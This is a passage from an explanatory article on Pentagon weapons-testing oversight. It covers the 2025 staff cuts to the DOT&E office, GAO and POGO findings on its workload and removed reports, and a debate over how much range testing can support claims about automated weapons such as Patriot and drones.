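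DOT&E gives Congress and the Pentagon's leaders a view of test results independent of the services buying the weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members. It previously had 82 civilians and 12 service members, according to DefenseScoop. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

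Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that, according to former officials, the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. That is plausible on the range, since the order did not apply to range safety offices. But the cuts could affect the safety of people near a weapon in combat, which depends partly on whether someone notices that the weapon's test results do not support its intended use.

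A year later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025 and that some staff were overseeing weapons outside their expertise. Staff told auditors that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services might use a faster acquisition process to avoid some tests.

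The office has shortened its list of programs, but not enough to offset the staff cuts. POGO, a government watchdog group, says the list fell from 251 programs to 152 after the cuts. The planned staff of 45 would have about 3.4 programs per person, up from 2.7 before.

Outsiders also have a harder time finding the office's reports. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the department called a security measure. In August, POGO found that the files were still online and published its own list of links to them. It argued that removing the links from the office's website appeared to violate federal law.

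### How much evidence is enough

People who think test evidence can suffice accept that no one can test everything. Doctors prescribe medicines and airlines fly aircraft after finite trials. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers similarly define the conditions a weapon will operate in, collect evidence, and build a case for how it will perform across all those conditions. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board was fairly optimistic, concluding that the Army could build the lessons into Patriot and its planned successor, mainly by giving operators more control.

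Skeptics reply that an enemy, unlike a disease, can study trial results and change its tactics. CNAS, which wants to improve testing rather than abandon it, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. Hawley became less optimistic about highly automated weapons over decades of work on Patriot. He suspects that the technology may be the easiest part to fix, and that preparing people and organizations to use it safely is harder.

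Optimism about range results is more justified when the claim is narrow. A few hundred varied flights could support the claim that one software version of a drone finds armored vehicles in open country, under known types of jamming, with a failure rate of about 1 percent, but no realistic number could support the broader claim that the drone will behave well in war.

A narrow claim about how a weapon will behave protects people only if commanders use the weapon within the limits of that claim. The Army's first guidance on Patriot set such a limit by ruling out the automatic mode, but the guidance lasted only until the mode seemed to work in 1991. Software could enforce some limits, though not reliably if an enemy has corrupted the drone's navigation. Commanders who are short of weapons will also have strong reasons to use a drone in untested conditions.
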